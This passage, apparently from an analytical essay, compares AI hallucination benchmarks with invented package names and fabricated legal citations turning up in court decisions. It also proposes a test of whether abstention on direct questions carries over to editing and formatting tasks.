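Two models can have the same average error rate but pose very different risks if one repeats the same errors more often. Suppose each model invents the package name in 1,000 of 20,000 mentions, a rate of 5 percent. One writes 1,000 different names once each, while the other writes ten names 100 times each. An attacker who registered one invented name could reach one of the first model's replies, or 100 of the second's.

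Most benchmark scores can't reveal such repetition, because each model answers each question once. Jackson and colleagues justify a single run by showing that the net score hardly changed when they repeated the test ten times with some of the models. That is good evidence that the average is stable, but a model could have given the same wrong answers each time or different ones that balanced out.

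Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times. The more often a model gave an answer, the more likely it was to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. This supports using agreement between runs to check short factual answers, but not package names, because models repeated some false names on every run.

Averages also conceal errors that models share. Churilov's five models all invented some of the same package names, so a second model would be useless as a check on those names. Artificial Analysis could look for the same pattern without running new tests, because dozens of models have answered the same 3,000 questions. For each question that several models got wrong, it could report how often they gave the same wrong answer. It could start with law, where a lawyer who consults two of five models that all name the same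 nonexistent case will become more confident that the case exists.

### Low rates and large numbers

Models can score very well on a benchmark and still put many invented cases into the public record. Charlotin's database has about 1,400 court decisions from 2026. Suppose that models invent a case in only one of every 1,000 replies to legal questions. If every invented case ended up in a court decision, 1.4 million questions in a year would produce that total. If only one in 100 did, it would take 140 million questions, or roughly 380,000 a day worldwide, and neither number is unrealistic.

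The same arithmetic limits what we can infer about a model from the public record. Hundreds of fake cases don't show that chatbots usually invent case law. But a developer can't dismiss the court cases by pointing to a rate of 0.1 percent, because that rate is a small risk for each user, while courts have to deal with the total from all users.

### What benchmarks record and courts do not

Benchmarks are far better evidence than the public record about the basic facts of each failure. A benchmark's operator knows which model replied, what settings and prompt were used, and how many other prompts there were. Most of the court entries involving American lawyers don't identify the tool, and a name such as "ChatGPT" may cover several versions. The prompts in *Mata* are known only because a judge ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

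Benchmarks are also fast and repeatable. A model released this month can have a score within days, whereas the papers and briefs it contributes to will take months to appear. Keeping questions private gives developers less chance to train on the answers. Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on its public and private questions across 86 models, so the public questions are a fair sample for other researchers to use.

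Above all, benchmarks can distinguish a model that knows more from one that guesses less, which a count of court cases can't do. On AA-Omniscience, two numbers make the difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon clear.

### Whether the scores predict invented references

Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short answers also do well in long replies filled with facts. Existing results on fabricated references and packages are mixed. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5 among the models with low hallucination rates, at 26 percent. It also had the lowest hallucination rate per package name of the five models in Churilov's test. But in Naser's test of scholarly references, it had the highest invention rate of ten models under the strict rule. Results for the gpt-oss models are more consistent. The larger one had a high hallucination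 rate on AA-Omniscience, and both invented most of their references in the biomedical test by Topaz's group.

Differences in settings, prompts and definitions could explain Haiku's uneven results, so these few comparisons are inconclusive. They are still a reason to be cautious about choosing a model for legal research by its abstention score alone.

A proper test would use the same facts in direct questions and in tasks. Researchers could take 1,000 real papers, from famous to obscure, and ask a model who wrote each one and where it appeared, allowing it to decline. In a separate session, they would include the same paper in a task, such as editing a paragraph that contains an incomplete citation to it or formatting a list that contains its identifier. They would do the same with court cases and software packages.

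The most informative papers would be those on which the model declined the direct question. Suppose there were 400. If the model also flagged nearly all of them as incomplete when editing, its benchmark score would be a good guide to its behaviour at work. If it filled in 300 of them with invented details, the benchmark would have measured a restraint that mostly disappears when the model has a task to finish. Some items should have no right answer, such as a paragraph whose claim no paper supports, so that better memory can't help.

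Running this on many models would show whether the scores predict invention in general, but a precise estimate would take a lot of them. If the correlation were 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 models, and from 0.32 to 0.64 with 86. Models from one developer resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be larger. The researchers would also have to account for accuracy, or they might find only that models with more knowledge invent less.

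AI companies could then supply the missing link to everyday use, by reporting what share of real requests are direct questions, drafting, editing or formatting. The overall rate is an average weighted by those shares:

invention rate in use = sum over tasks of (share of requests × invention rate in that task)

Suppose a model invents a reference in 1 percent of direct questions and 4 percent of other tasks. If direct questions made up a tenth of requests, the model would invent a reference in 3.7 percent of all requests, but a benchmark made only of direct questions would measure 1 percent.
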